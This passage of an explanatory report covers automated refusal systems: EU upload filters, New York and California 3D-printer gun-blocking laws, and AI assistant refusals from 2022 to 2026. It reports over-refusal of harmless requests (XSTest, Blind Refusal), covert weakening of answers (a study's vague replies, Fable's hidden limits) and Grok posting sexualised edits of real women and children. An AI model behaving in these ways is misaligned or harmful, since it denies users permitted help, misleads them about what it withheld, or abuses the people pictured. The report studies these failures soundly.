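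The European Commission's review may eventually provide some of this evidence. The Commission had said it would assess the overall effect of Article 17 no sooner than 7 June 2026, and some countries were still implementing the directive in mid-2024. In May 2026 it asked the public how the directive was working (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). COMMUNIA (2026) reports that Sabina Tsakova, a Commission official, said the evaluation would focus on practical experience rather than on whether each country had complied.

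*Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), from the European Pirates, a political party that campaigns for digital rights, argues that the directive has fragmented in practice. It also warns against blocking live piracy unless a judge approves it first and there is proper accountability for overblocking, and cites Italy's Piracy Shield system as evidence of what goes wrong.

The Commission seems reluctant to reopen the argument over Article 17. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reports that the Commission is giving priority to a separate, narrower initiative that will deal with generative AI and live piracy, among other subjects. The CJEU also doesn't seem to have said since 2022 how many mistakes an adequate filter may make. Unless the Commission or the CJEU acts, national courts will have to decide this case by case, and only when an uploader is willing to sue over a blocked video.

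## Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts, 2026

The European directive exposes platforms to liability and leaves them to choose a filter. In 2026 New York and California passed more direct laws, which would require companies selling 3D printers there to equip the printers to check every design and refuse to make guns. Neither requirement has taken effect, and each can lapse or stall if experts find no workable way to check designs.

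A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by laying down thin layers of plastic. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some now cost only a few hundred dollars. People use them to make toys, artificial limbs, aircraft parts and guns.

### Guns without serial numbers

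Homemade guns often have no serial number, so police find them hard to trace, and people who make their own avoid a licensed dealer's background check. According to a US Department of Justice report cited by Lieb, police referred nearly 27,500 privately made guns linked to crimes to federal authorities in 2023, compared with about 1,600 in 2017. The report gives no separate figure for 3D-printed guns. Many privately made guns start as kits, and some of the increase may be because police have become better at recognising and reporting them.

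States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that about 92,700 suspected homemade guns were traced over those seven years and linked to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes. New York police believe a printed gun was probably used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Everytown, a gun control group, describes a case involving 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, California. The EFF objects that nearly all gun violence involves commercially made guns. Nobody can calculate how many crimes even a perfect block would prevent, because nobody knows what share of the recovered guns were printed.

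Making these guns was often illegal already. California's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (LegiScan, 2023) banned anyone but a licensed manufacturer from printing a firearm. Colorado and Washington State passed similar bans in 2026. These laws punish the person who makes the gun, usually after it exists, but New York and California also want the printer to stop the job.

### New York's law

New York's governor signed the printer requirement on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a printer from starting any job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has examined the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, major components, and devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A printer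 that followed this wording would refuse every design the software hadn't cleared, whereas a copier copies every page on which it doesn't find the banknote mark.

The law also counts machines that cut a shape out of solid material as 3D printers, so it covers a workshop's computer-controlled milling machine. It has no exemption for factories, schools or film studios.

The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services may, but doesn't have to, build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized. If it does, it must make the library available to printer makers, software companies and other experts, who may not publish it. The law doesn't require printers to use the library. The software has to determine whether a file could be used to make a gun, which could include a design nobody has seen before. Taken literally, this calls for a classifier, not just matching against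 known designs.

A working group of experts must recommend the technical standards. The state had 90 days to convene it, and the group then has a year to report. The division has another nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If the group first met on the last permitted day, 25 August 2026, the ban would start in late May 2029 at the latest. But if the group finds that the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds that it is.

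The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts only one kind of buyer from its sales ban. Someone with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence may buy a printer without blocking technology, after the attorney general has checked the licences and approved the purchase in writing. The exemption doesn't help a plumber whose pipe fitting resembles a gun barrel. Jason Sheldon, the designer who had the Bank of England's permission, would have liked a similar override for Photoshop.

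States Newsroom reports a fine of $5,000 per product, but the fine may not apply to ordinary printer companies. It applies to a "gun industry member", which the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) defines as a business that deals in guns, ammunition, accessories, gun parts or gun-making code. The fine is also per "qualified product", a term whose definition doesn't mention printers. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

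### California's late amendment

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had announced it in February with Everytown. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), describes the blocking technology in almost the same words as New York's law. The software must check for firearms, as the state's penal code defines them, and for machine gun conversion devices.

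The bill originally had fixed deadlines. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed a version that would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish performance standards and a list of printers whose makers had attested that the printers met them. In that version, the ban on selling other printers was due to start on 1 December 2029.

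In August the Senate removed those deadlines and made the scheme depend on ASTM International, an independent body that writes industrial standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking guns on 3D printers. The department has to act only if such a standard exists and shows that the technology is feasible. It then has up to 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban starts one year later.

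If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the ban would start in July 2030. If ASTM published one just before the cut-off of 1 July 2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032. If there is still no standard on that date, the department can stop looking, and the law would remain in place without requiring anyone to do anything.

ASTM decides whether the law takes effect, but it doesn't fully control what the law would require. The department may add to ASTM's standard, depart from it, or borrow from another state's rules, possibly New York's. California plans no state library of gun designs, but a private company could build one, because the state protects people from being sued for distributing gun-making files only to develop and test blocking technology or to maintain a library for that purpose.

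Besides the deadlines, the amendments removed a $25,000 penalty and an exemption for industrial printers, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). The legislature's summaries, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), show that an earlier version would have made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns. They also suggest that the first August version called only for guidance, and that lawmakers restored the sales ban on 28 August, three days before the final vote. The final law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry and lets the department add other exceptions.

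California's ban covers anyone who sells a printer, so once it starts, selling an old one second-hand would apparently be illegal too. New York's wording has the same effect. Headlines such as the one in Morales (2026), *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, say that existing machines are exempt, which is true for people who keep their printers.

The trade writer Kerry Stevenson suspects that senators knew the bill couldn't work but didn't want to be seen voting against gun control, so they left it to ASTM to stop it. He gives no evidence of what the senators intended. A more respectable reason to wait for a standard is that a legislature has no good way of judging whether software can recognise a gun part. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), Stevenson predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard. That seems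 too confident, since companies that sell detection software would benefit from one.

### Recognising a gun part by its shape

Design files describe an object's shape, often as a mesh of small triangles covering its surface. Software can measure the object's dimensions, curves, holes and other structural features and compare them with those of known gun parts. If the match is close enough, the printer refuses the job. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree or flower from a photo.

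Detecting gun parts is much less reliable than detecting banknotes, because central banks can print a mark on every note, but nobody can make gun designers add one. The software has to rely on a part's shape, which the part needs in order to work and which harmless objects may share. A gun barrel, for example, is a tube, and tubes have many other uses.

Rory Mir of the EFF cites an S-shaped wall hook that might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Stevenson mentions a model of a hand drill. According to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, the technology could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components.

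Loosening the threshold for "similar enough" catches more gun parts that differ from those on file, but it also blocks more hooks and pipes. Libraries faced the same choice with their web filters. Since almost all print jobs are harmless, even a small false positive rate could mean that most refusals are mistakes.

Some gun parts are probably much harder for software to recognise than others. The complete frame of a well-known pistol is large and fairly distinctive, so software may be able to recognise it with few errors. Conversion devices are small and simple, so harmless objects are more likely to resemble them, but they are among the parts that lawmakers most want to stop.

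Even a correct match doesn't show that a print job is illegal. A replica for a stage play can have the same outer shape as a real gun. California exempts printers used exclusively for props, which would help a studio with its own machine but not a theatre club that shares one with a school. Photoshop's detector has the same limitation, because it can recognise a banknote but can't tell whether the user is a counterfeiter. But central banks could give designers official images that Photoshop would open, whereas nobody can supply an official pipe design that every printer will accept.

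### The case for the laws

Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters' argument for the block as a bet that most people who might print a gun will give up if their printer refuses. The central banks similarly wanted Photoshop to deter casual copying. States Newsroom describes two high school students in Maryland who took guns to school and, according to police, had a 3D printer at home. A refusal might well stop a curious teenager but would be less likely to stop a dealer who makes guns for sale.

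Samuel Levy of Everytown calls 3D printing "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns". He and his colleagues worry most about people who can't legally buy a gun, such as children and people with felony convictions. Everytown lists the California Police Chiefs Association, the California Medical Association and the city of Los Angeles among the California bill's supporters.

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-comparison software, told Lieb that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this task. Physna would presumably benefit from a law requiring such software, but he may be right about the search itself. However, finding similar shapes in a large collection is different from deciding which of them are guns, and the number of harmless jobs the printer refuses depends on that decision.

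In June, twenty prosecutors asked the printer companies Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to add blocking technology without waiting for a law, according to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026). Adobe added a banknote detector to Photoshop in response to a similar request. A company that adds a detector voluntarily can reject one that makes too many mistakes, as Adobe did. Once a sales ban applies, a company that finds the approved software inaccurate must either use it anyway or stop selling printers in the state.

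### A supporter who thinks they won't work

The Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it "more of a political statement than anything else". He expects criminals to find other ways of making guns. A trade group might still support such a law to avoid seeming indifferent to gun crime, but Decker didn't give that as his reason.

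Bruce Schneier, the security expert who praised Photoshop's banknote detector in 2004, rejects the printer laws. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he understands the aim but compares the method to DRM, the copy protection on digital films and music. Both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing, and he thinks this doesn't work.

That argument also seems to apply to the banknote detector, which has lasted more than twenty years on ordinary computers, partly because it never had to stop everyone. Schneier's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a printer can stop a determined gunmaker, but a refusal might still discourage a casual one. The burden on everyone else would depend on how often the software makes mistakes, and comparing shapes seems much more error-prone than detecting a planted mark.

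In 2004, Declan McCullagh objected that the EU's plan for banknotes depended on users being unable to change their software. A mandatory detector in 3D printers also faces this objection. Some printers use open-source software, whose developers would have to comply with a rule better suited to closed products.

### Privacy and what printers might refuse next

The software has to examine every design to find the few that are for guns. Mir warns that if printers send designs to an online service for checking, artists and companies risk exposing work they want to keep private. Fabbaloo says that every printer would have to be online. Neither law requires this, and both would allow the check to happen inside the printer. But New York's ban on publishing its library might make manufacturers reluctant to put a copy on every machine, and checking designs on their own servers would be the easy alternative.

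The EFF also expects manufacturers to use the requirement to lock in customers and collect their data. It complains that New York's working group doesn't have to meet in public or protect consumers. Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped a rule that buyers must collect their printers in person, and reduced the penalty for sharing gun-making files from a felony to a misdemeanour.

Neither law sets a maximum false positive rate, gives customers a way to contest a refusal, or specifies what information the printer must give them. The rules could add all of these later. For now, lawful print jobs have no protection comparable to what the European directive gives lawful uploads.

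Barros Farrar also reports a worry that governments or companies will extend the block to other objects. Her examples include protest symbols, the printed whistles that demonstrators used against US immigration officers, spare parts that are hard to buy, and fan art. There are no current plans to do this, and New York's library may contain only gun designs. Photoshop's critics made a similar prediction and were wrong. But shape comparison is closer to Apple's plan for scanning photos, because it can search for any object added to its list.

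Barros Farrar also thinks manufacturers may add the software to printers everywhere because New York and California are such large markets. Customers in states without such a law could then get printers that refuse some jobs.

### Gun rights and the courts

Gun-rights groups object to the aim as well as the method. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association (NRA) calls homemade guns a "time-honored American tradition" and says that the laws restrict only people who obey them. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, warned in *California* (2026) that the bill would turn every 3D printer into a device under government oversight. William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation, which brings lawsuits over gun laws, wants stricter enforcement against violent criminals instead.

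Nobody seems to have sued over either state's printer requirement by early December 2026. That isn't surprising, since neither requirement has yet forced anyone to change a printer or caused a print job to be refused. Sack told States Newsroom that his group was watching new laws and choosing its cases strategically.

In the nearest recent ruling, a federal appeals court sided in February 2026 with New Jersey's attorney general against Defense Distributed, a company that had distributed code for printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect purely functional computer code. This will help states defend limits on gun-making files, but it doesn't settle whether a state may require software that also blocks harmless prints, such as a sculpture. In the 2003 library case, several justices relied on adults being able to have the filter switched off, and the printer laws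 offer ordinary customers no such override. But the library case was also about conditions attached to public money, so a court might not treat it as a close precedent.

As far as the public can tell, work on the standards has barely begun. ASTM had nothing on the subject in August, and Morales said in October that its standard was still unwritten. New York was due to convene its working group by late August but doesn't seem to have announced whether it did. No printer yet runs software approved under either law, so there are no data on how many guns such software would stop or how many harmless objects it would refuse.

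## How AI assistants refuse and how users respond, 2022 to 2026

Unlike 3D printers, AI assistants have refused requests for years. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have counted the assistants' mistakes and asked people what they think of the refusals.

### Alarming words

Early chatbots often declined harmless requests because of a single word. When someone asked Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, where to buy a can of coke, it replied that it couldn't help people obtain illegal drugs.

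*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this problem with 250 safe questions of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, while others ask about violence in a video game or private details of a fictional character. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words in the safe ones as possible. For instance, a safe question about killing a Python process has an unsafe partner about killing a person.

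The researchers read all the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it both refused and helped, for example by declining to discuss "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. The table shows how often each model refused the safe questions. A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
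|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Without its safety prompt, Mistral's model refused hardly any safe questions, but it also answered the most unsafe ones. Adding the prompt reduced the unsafe answers but caused more needless refusals, much as a stricter setting did on a library's web filter. GPT-4 did better on both counts. It refused all but one of the unsafe questions, and 13 of the 16 safe questions it fully refused were about fictional characters, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number.

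Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted too strongly to particular words. The web filters of the 1990s had the same fault, but they had only the words to work with. When a question was about a game, Llama 2 usually identified this and refused anyway. Even without its system prompt, it refused to help someone beat a partner at checkers.

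These percentages are more useful for comparing models. They don't show how often the models refused ordinary requests, because the researchers wrote the questions to provoke mistaken refusals. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a later test with 80,000 prompts, which ranked 32 models by safety and by how often they refused harmless requests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they were identical. So most developers were still relying on over-refusal to make their models safe, even though GPT-4 had already done fairly well on both.

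Some requests are hard to judge even for a model that understands every word. In an early version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some common methods, and OpenAI marked "I can't help with that" as a bad one. A thief could get the same list by asking the same question, which the company accepted as "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior".

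### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI published a training method that relies less on guessing who is asking. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin with a failure of the older method, which taught models to either comply fully or refuse. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for identical technical details about igniting a firework material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, so someone with a bad purpose could get the details by choosing the drier wording.

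The new method, called safe completion, has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's policy on that subject, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The assistant learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives.

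In the second stage, the assistant writes answers and other models score them. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. Safe alternatives count as helpful even if they don't fulfil the request. Some invented scores for a risky request show the effect of multiplying:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
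| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a few details removed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training gives no reward for a dangerous answer, however useful, and little for a bare refusal, even though it is completely safe. Over many rounds, the assistant should therefore move towards answers that are both safe and useful.

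OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The score used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier, so the assistant may describe in general terms how car thieves work. The user's purpose still matters if it is obvious. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the assistant politely refuses even questions it would otherwise answer.

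Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model graded the answers. The share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3 on ambiguous requests, and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

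People then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three to five reviewers judged each pair.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model: safe completion vs refusal training | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

The remaining pairs were ties on helpfulness. The first row is the better evidence for the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety.

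The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The smaller model got slightly worse at refusing openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though the researchers think most of the extra failures were minor.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own method. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal the lowest possible helpfulness score and gave credit for alternatives, which is also roughly what was rewarded in training. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, but much of the help there consisted of warnings and safer suggestions. Gains on harmless requests were small. The human reviewers' ratings are more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, but they were judging other people's conversations and had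 no task of their own to finish.

A wrong guess about the user does less harm when the response is milder, as with the printer that Herley and his colleagues proposed. A chemist who gets a general explanation is better off than one who gets a bare refusal, though she still doesn't have the details she needs.

### The companies' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules their models should follow. OpenAI adopted safe completion as the Model Spec's standard style of refusal in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the same revision set the order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No one can override a Root rule in any conversation. A developer who builds a product on the model can restrict what its users may ask for, and users can change what the developer has left open. Guidelines are defaults that any higher level can override.

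Under the October 2025 text (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or safe completion. Since December 2025, ChatGPT has had extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which it should refuse to take part in violent or sexualised role play or to help a teenager hide dangerous behaviour.

The newest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgement. It removes most of the detailed guidance on style and reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the company's notice of the revision, dated 29 October 2026.

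Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mainly on judgement. It lists a few things Claude must never do, regardless of who asks or why, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people or producing sexual material about children. For almost everything else, Claude must weigh an answer's likely benefits against its likely harm.

The constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to be safe, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should give it. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This is the same base-rate calculation that matters for any detector, with the severity of the harm added. Claude doesn't know the real proportions,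 though, and a company that studies its traffic could probably estimate them much better.

Anthropic uses the term "operators" for businesses that build on Claude. Operators can limit Claude to a subject, relax some of its defaults, and let their users change some settings, but they can't make it work against those users. Even when an operator restricts it, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

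Both companies' rules favour open refusals. Claude may decline without giving a reason, but it must not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Under the Model Spec's 2025 editions, the assistant similarly had to make clear where its answer departed from the request. Five months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5. This was hard to reconcile with the principle of open refusal, because the company was doing to its customers what it had told Claude not to do.

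A model may not follow its company's published rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) promised that people could explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". In March 2026 the company was still working on this, and updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday conversation, to reduce the "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats that users had complained about.

### The pictures Grok should have refused

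An assistant can also refuse too little. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children.

X first restricted image editing on the site to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the abuse into a premium service. In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation. The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations that month.

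A request to undress the woman in a photograph isn't hard to recognise. A few such requests are innocent, for example from a woman editing her own holiday picture, but Grok couldn't verify consent, and a mistaken refusal would have done her very little harm. The users who made the abusive pictures had no reason to complain, so the complaints came from the women in them and from governments.

### How users rate refusals

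Most studies of refusals collect the opinions of the people who made the requests. The largest, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two AI models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, where the model lacks some ability or information.

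| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals did even worse against ordinary answers, winning only 4% of the time. After adjusting for the models, answer length and other factors, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

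He suggests that people resent an ethical refusal because it seems to judge them. He may be right, but the two kinds of refusal also come in response to different requests. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model has access to it, the model that admits this may be compared with one that invents a number. A model that declines to write a rude joke is more likely to be compared with one that writes it.

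People were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation software had flagged the prompt and 7% if it hadn't. For prompts about illicit activity, they won 15%, lost only 34% and tied the rest. But the software flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. This suggests that many of these refusals were unnecessary, although the unflagged 70% isn't an over-refusal rate, because the software probably missed some harmful requests.

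Longer ethical refusals also won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of winning, a large difference when the average is 8%. Pasch couldn't tell whether people liked the explanations, the alternatives or simply the extra text.

Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they do in everyday use, because users often see a full answer beside the refusal. Its visitors also come to test AI models, and some presumably try to provoke refusals. Even there, only 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals.

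Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a controlled experiment to find out which kind of refusal people mind least. They had 480 people in the United States each ask simulated chatbots eight questions and rate the replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants were given a motive to imagine for each question. For example, someone asking for classic jokes was either compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The researchers had prepared a full answer and four kinds of refusal for every question. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the reported effects.

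| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Vague answer ("partial compliance") | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

An explanation raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and transparency by 1.5 points compared with a flat refusal. People evidently noticed the reason and credited the chatbot for it, but they still hadn't got what they asked for. The vague answer did much better, and the researchers recommend it as the best way to refuse.

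This recommendation has a serious problem. The researchers told the AI model that wrote the vague answers to appear cooperative, leave out specifics and never mention that it was holding anything back, which is silent suppression. Participants rated these answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because many of them didn't realise that the chatbot had withheld anything. Fable's users objected once they learned of its weakened answers, but the experiment had no stage at which participants found out.

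The result therefore isn't good evidence for OpenAI's safe completions, although both methods give general information and leave out the details. In the paper's example, GPT-5 says it can't help with detailed instructions, then offers what it can. The nearest equivalent in the experiment is the refusal with alternatives, which satisfied people about as well as an explained refusal. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the most useful comparison, an answer that gave substantial general information and openly stated its limits.

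They also conclude that participants with a malicious motive reacted worse to being refused than those with a benign one, but their figures show the opposite. One group of participants saw the chatbots answer benign requests and refuse malicious ones, and the other group saw the reverse. The statistical model includes the motive, the type of reply, the combination of the two, and whether the chatbot refused the right person. The motive and the reply determine the last of these, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. When all the effects are added up, a flat refusal lowers satisfaction by about 3.9 points for a benign motive and about 3.0 for a malicious one, compared with a full answer. This agrees with the Chatbot Arena data, where people were more forgiving of refusals that had a good reason.

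Even so, participants pretending to have a malicious motive preferred a full answer to any refusal. Most of the questions were innocuous, such as "How do vaccines work?" Flatly refusing that question is absurd whatever the motive. Because the motives were pretended and the questions mostly harmless, the experiment provides a good deal of evidence about over-refusal but very little about how people react when an assistant declines to help with something dangerous.

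The researchers also examined why assistants seldom gave vague answers unprompted. They tested nine AI models, which mostly refused in other ways, and six programs that score answers, including some that developers use in training. The scoring programs often ranked the vague answer lowest. Zheng and colleagues see this as a gap between training and what users want. The low rankings could also be reasonable, since a deliberately vague answer is neither helpful nor honest about its limits.

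More basically, user ratings leave out everyone except the user. A man who wants a sexualised picture of a colleague will rate a refusal badly, but the colleague isn't asked. In a milder case from El Touny's survey, Gemini declined to complete a learner's assignment but offered to explain the task and suggest references. The learner may have been annoyed, but El Touny thought the refusal made sense from a teacher's point of view. Ratings are good evidence about which wording irritates users least, and some evidence about whether to refuse when a request could harm only the user. They can't settle how much annoyance is worth accepting to protect someone else.

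### Requests to get round a bad rule

XSTest's safe questions only look harmful. Pattison and colleagues studied a harder kind of request, where the user does want to break a rule but the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A tenant might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a journalist might want to evade an authoritarian government's censors. They use the term "blind refusal" for cases where a model declines such a request without considering whether the rule deserves to be obeyed.

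The researchers sorted the reasons for breaking a rule into four groups: the authority has no right to impose it, its content is indefensible, someone is applying it unfairly, or the rule is good but the user has a compelling reason for an exception. They combined these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and churches. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, then wrote 1,290 requests in the style of internet forum posts. About 210 were controls, in which the rule was fair and a good assistant should refuse to help break it.

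AI judges rejected any case where a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule, or where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the final cases and approved 98% of them. The researchers put the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers. It agreed closely with two human reviewers about whether a model had helped.

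The models helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished between the two. But they still declined three quarters of the requests that the researchers thought they should have granted. Danger explains part of this, because another AI check found that 57.4% of the requests about bad rules needed information that could be dangerous in its own right, for example about computer security. But the models also declined 59.6% of the remaining requests.

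The models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of the controls, so it was mostly more willing to help people break rules of any kind. Claude and Gemini were the best at telling good rules from bad ones. *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the study, reports that these two often considered whether the request was valid and whether the user was trustworthy.

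The three-quarters figure depends on a strict definition of help. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as declining if it offered sympathy, general information or advice about official channels but didn't enable the user to do what they had asked. OpenAI's grader for safe completions would have given many such answers a decent score for offering useful alternatives. A tenant who learns how to challenge a discriminatory policy has received some help, though perhaps not in time to keep the flat. The study excluded requests for that kind of advice because it was about people who wanted to get round the rule.

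Its most striking claim is that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. GPT-5.4 classified the models as having discussed the rule's legitimacy in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, and in more than half of those they refused. But the human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 was too quick to find such discussion, so the true share is probably lower. That would mean fewer of the refusals followed any real thought about the rule.

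Assistants also have a good reason to hesitate that the test couldn't capture. Every request contained enough facts to show that the rule was bad, and the researchers treated those facts as true. A real assistant usually has only the user's account. Someone who wants to dodge a fair safety inspection can describe the inspector as corrupt, and if assistants helped whenever the story was convincing, people would learn to make up convincing stories. The risk of being deceived matters most when breaking the rule could hurt somebody. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to help a homeowner get round a housing association's absurd rule, because a false story would do little harm.

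Pattison and colleagues worry about people taking these questions to AI assistants instead of public forums. On a site like Reddit, other tenants can find one tenant's question about a bad landlord, and the answers to it, for years. If people stop asking there and the assistants decline to answer, that store of advice will stop growing. The study didn't measure whether this is happening, and developers have since replaced the early 2026 models it tested.

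## Which lessons carry over to AI assistants

Most criminal laws punish people after they break them, whereas a copier that rejects banknotes makes counterfeiting harder to commit. Four writers on law examined this kind of prevention between 2006 and 2013, and their arguments help explain which lessons from the older tools still hold for AI assistants.

### Preventing crime instead of punishing it

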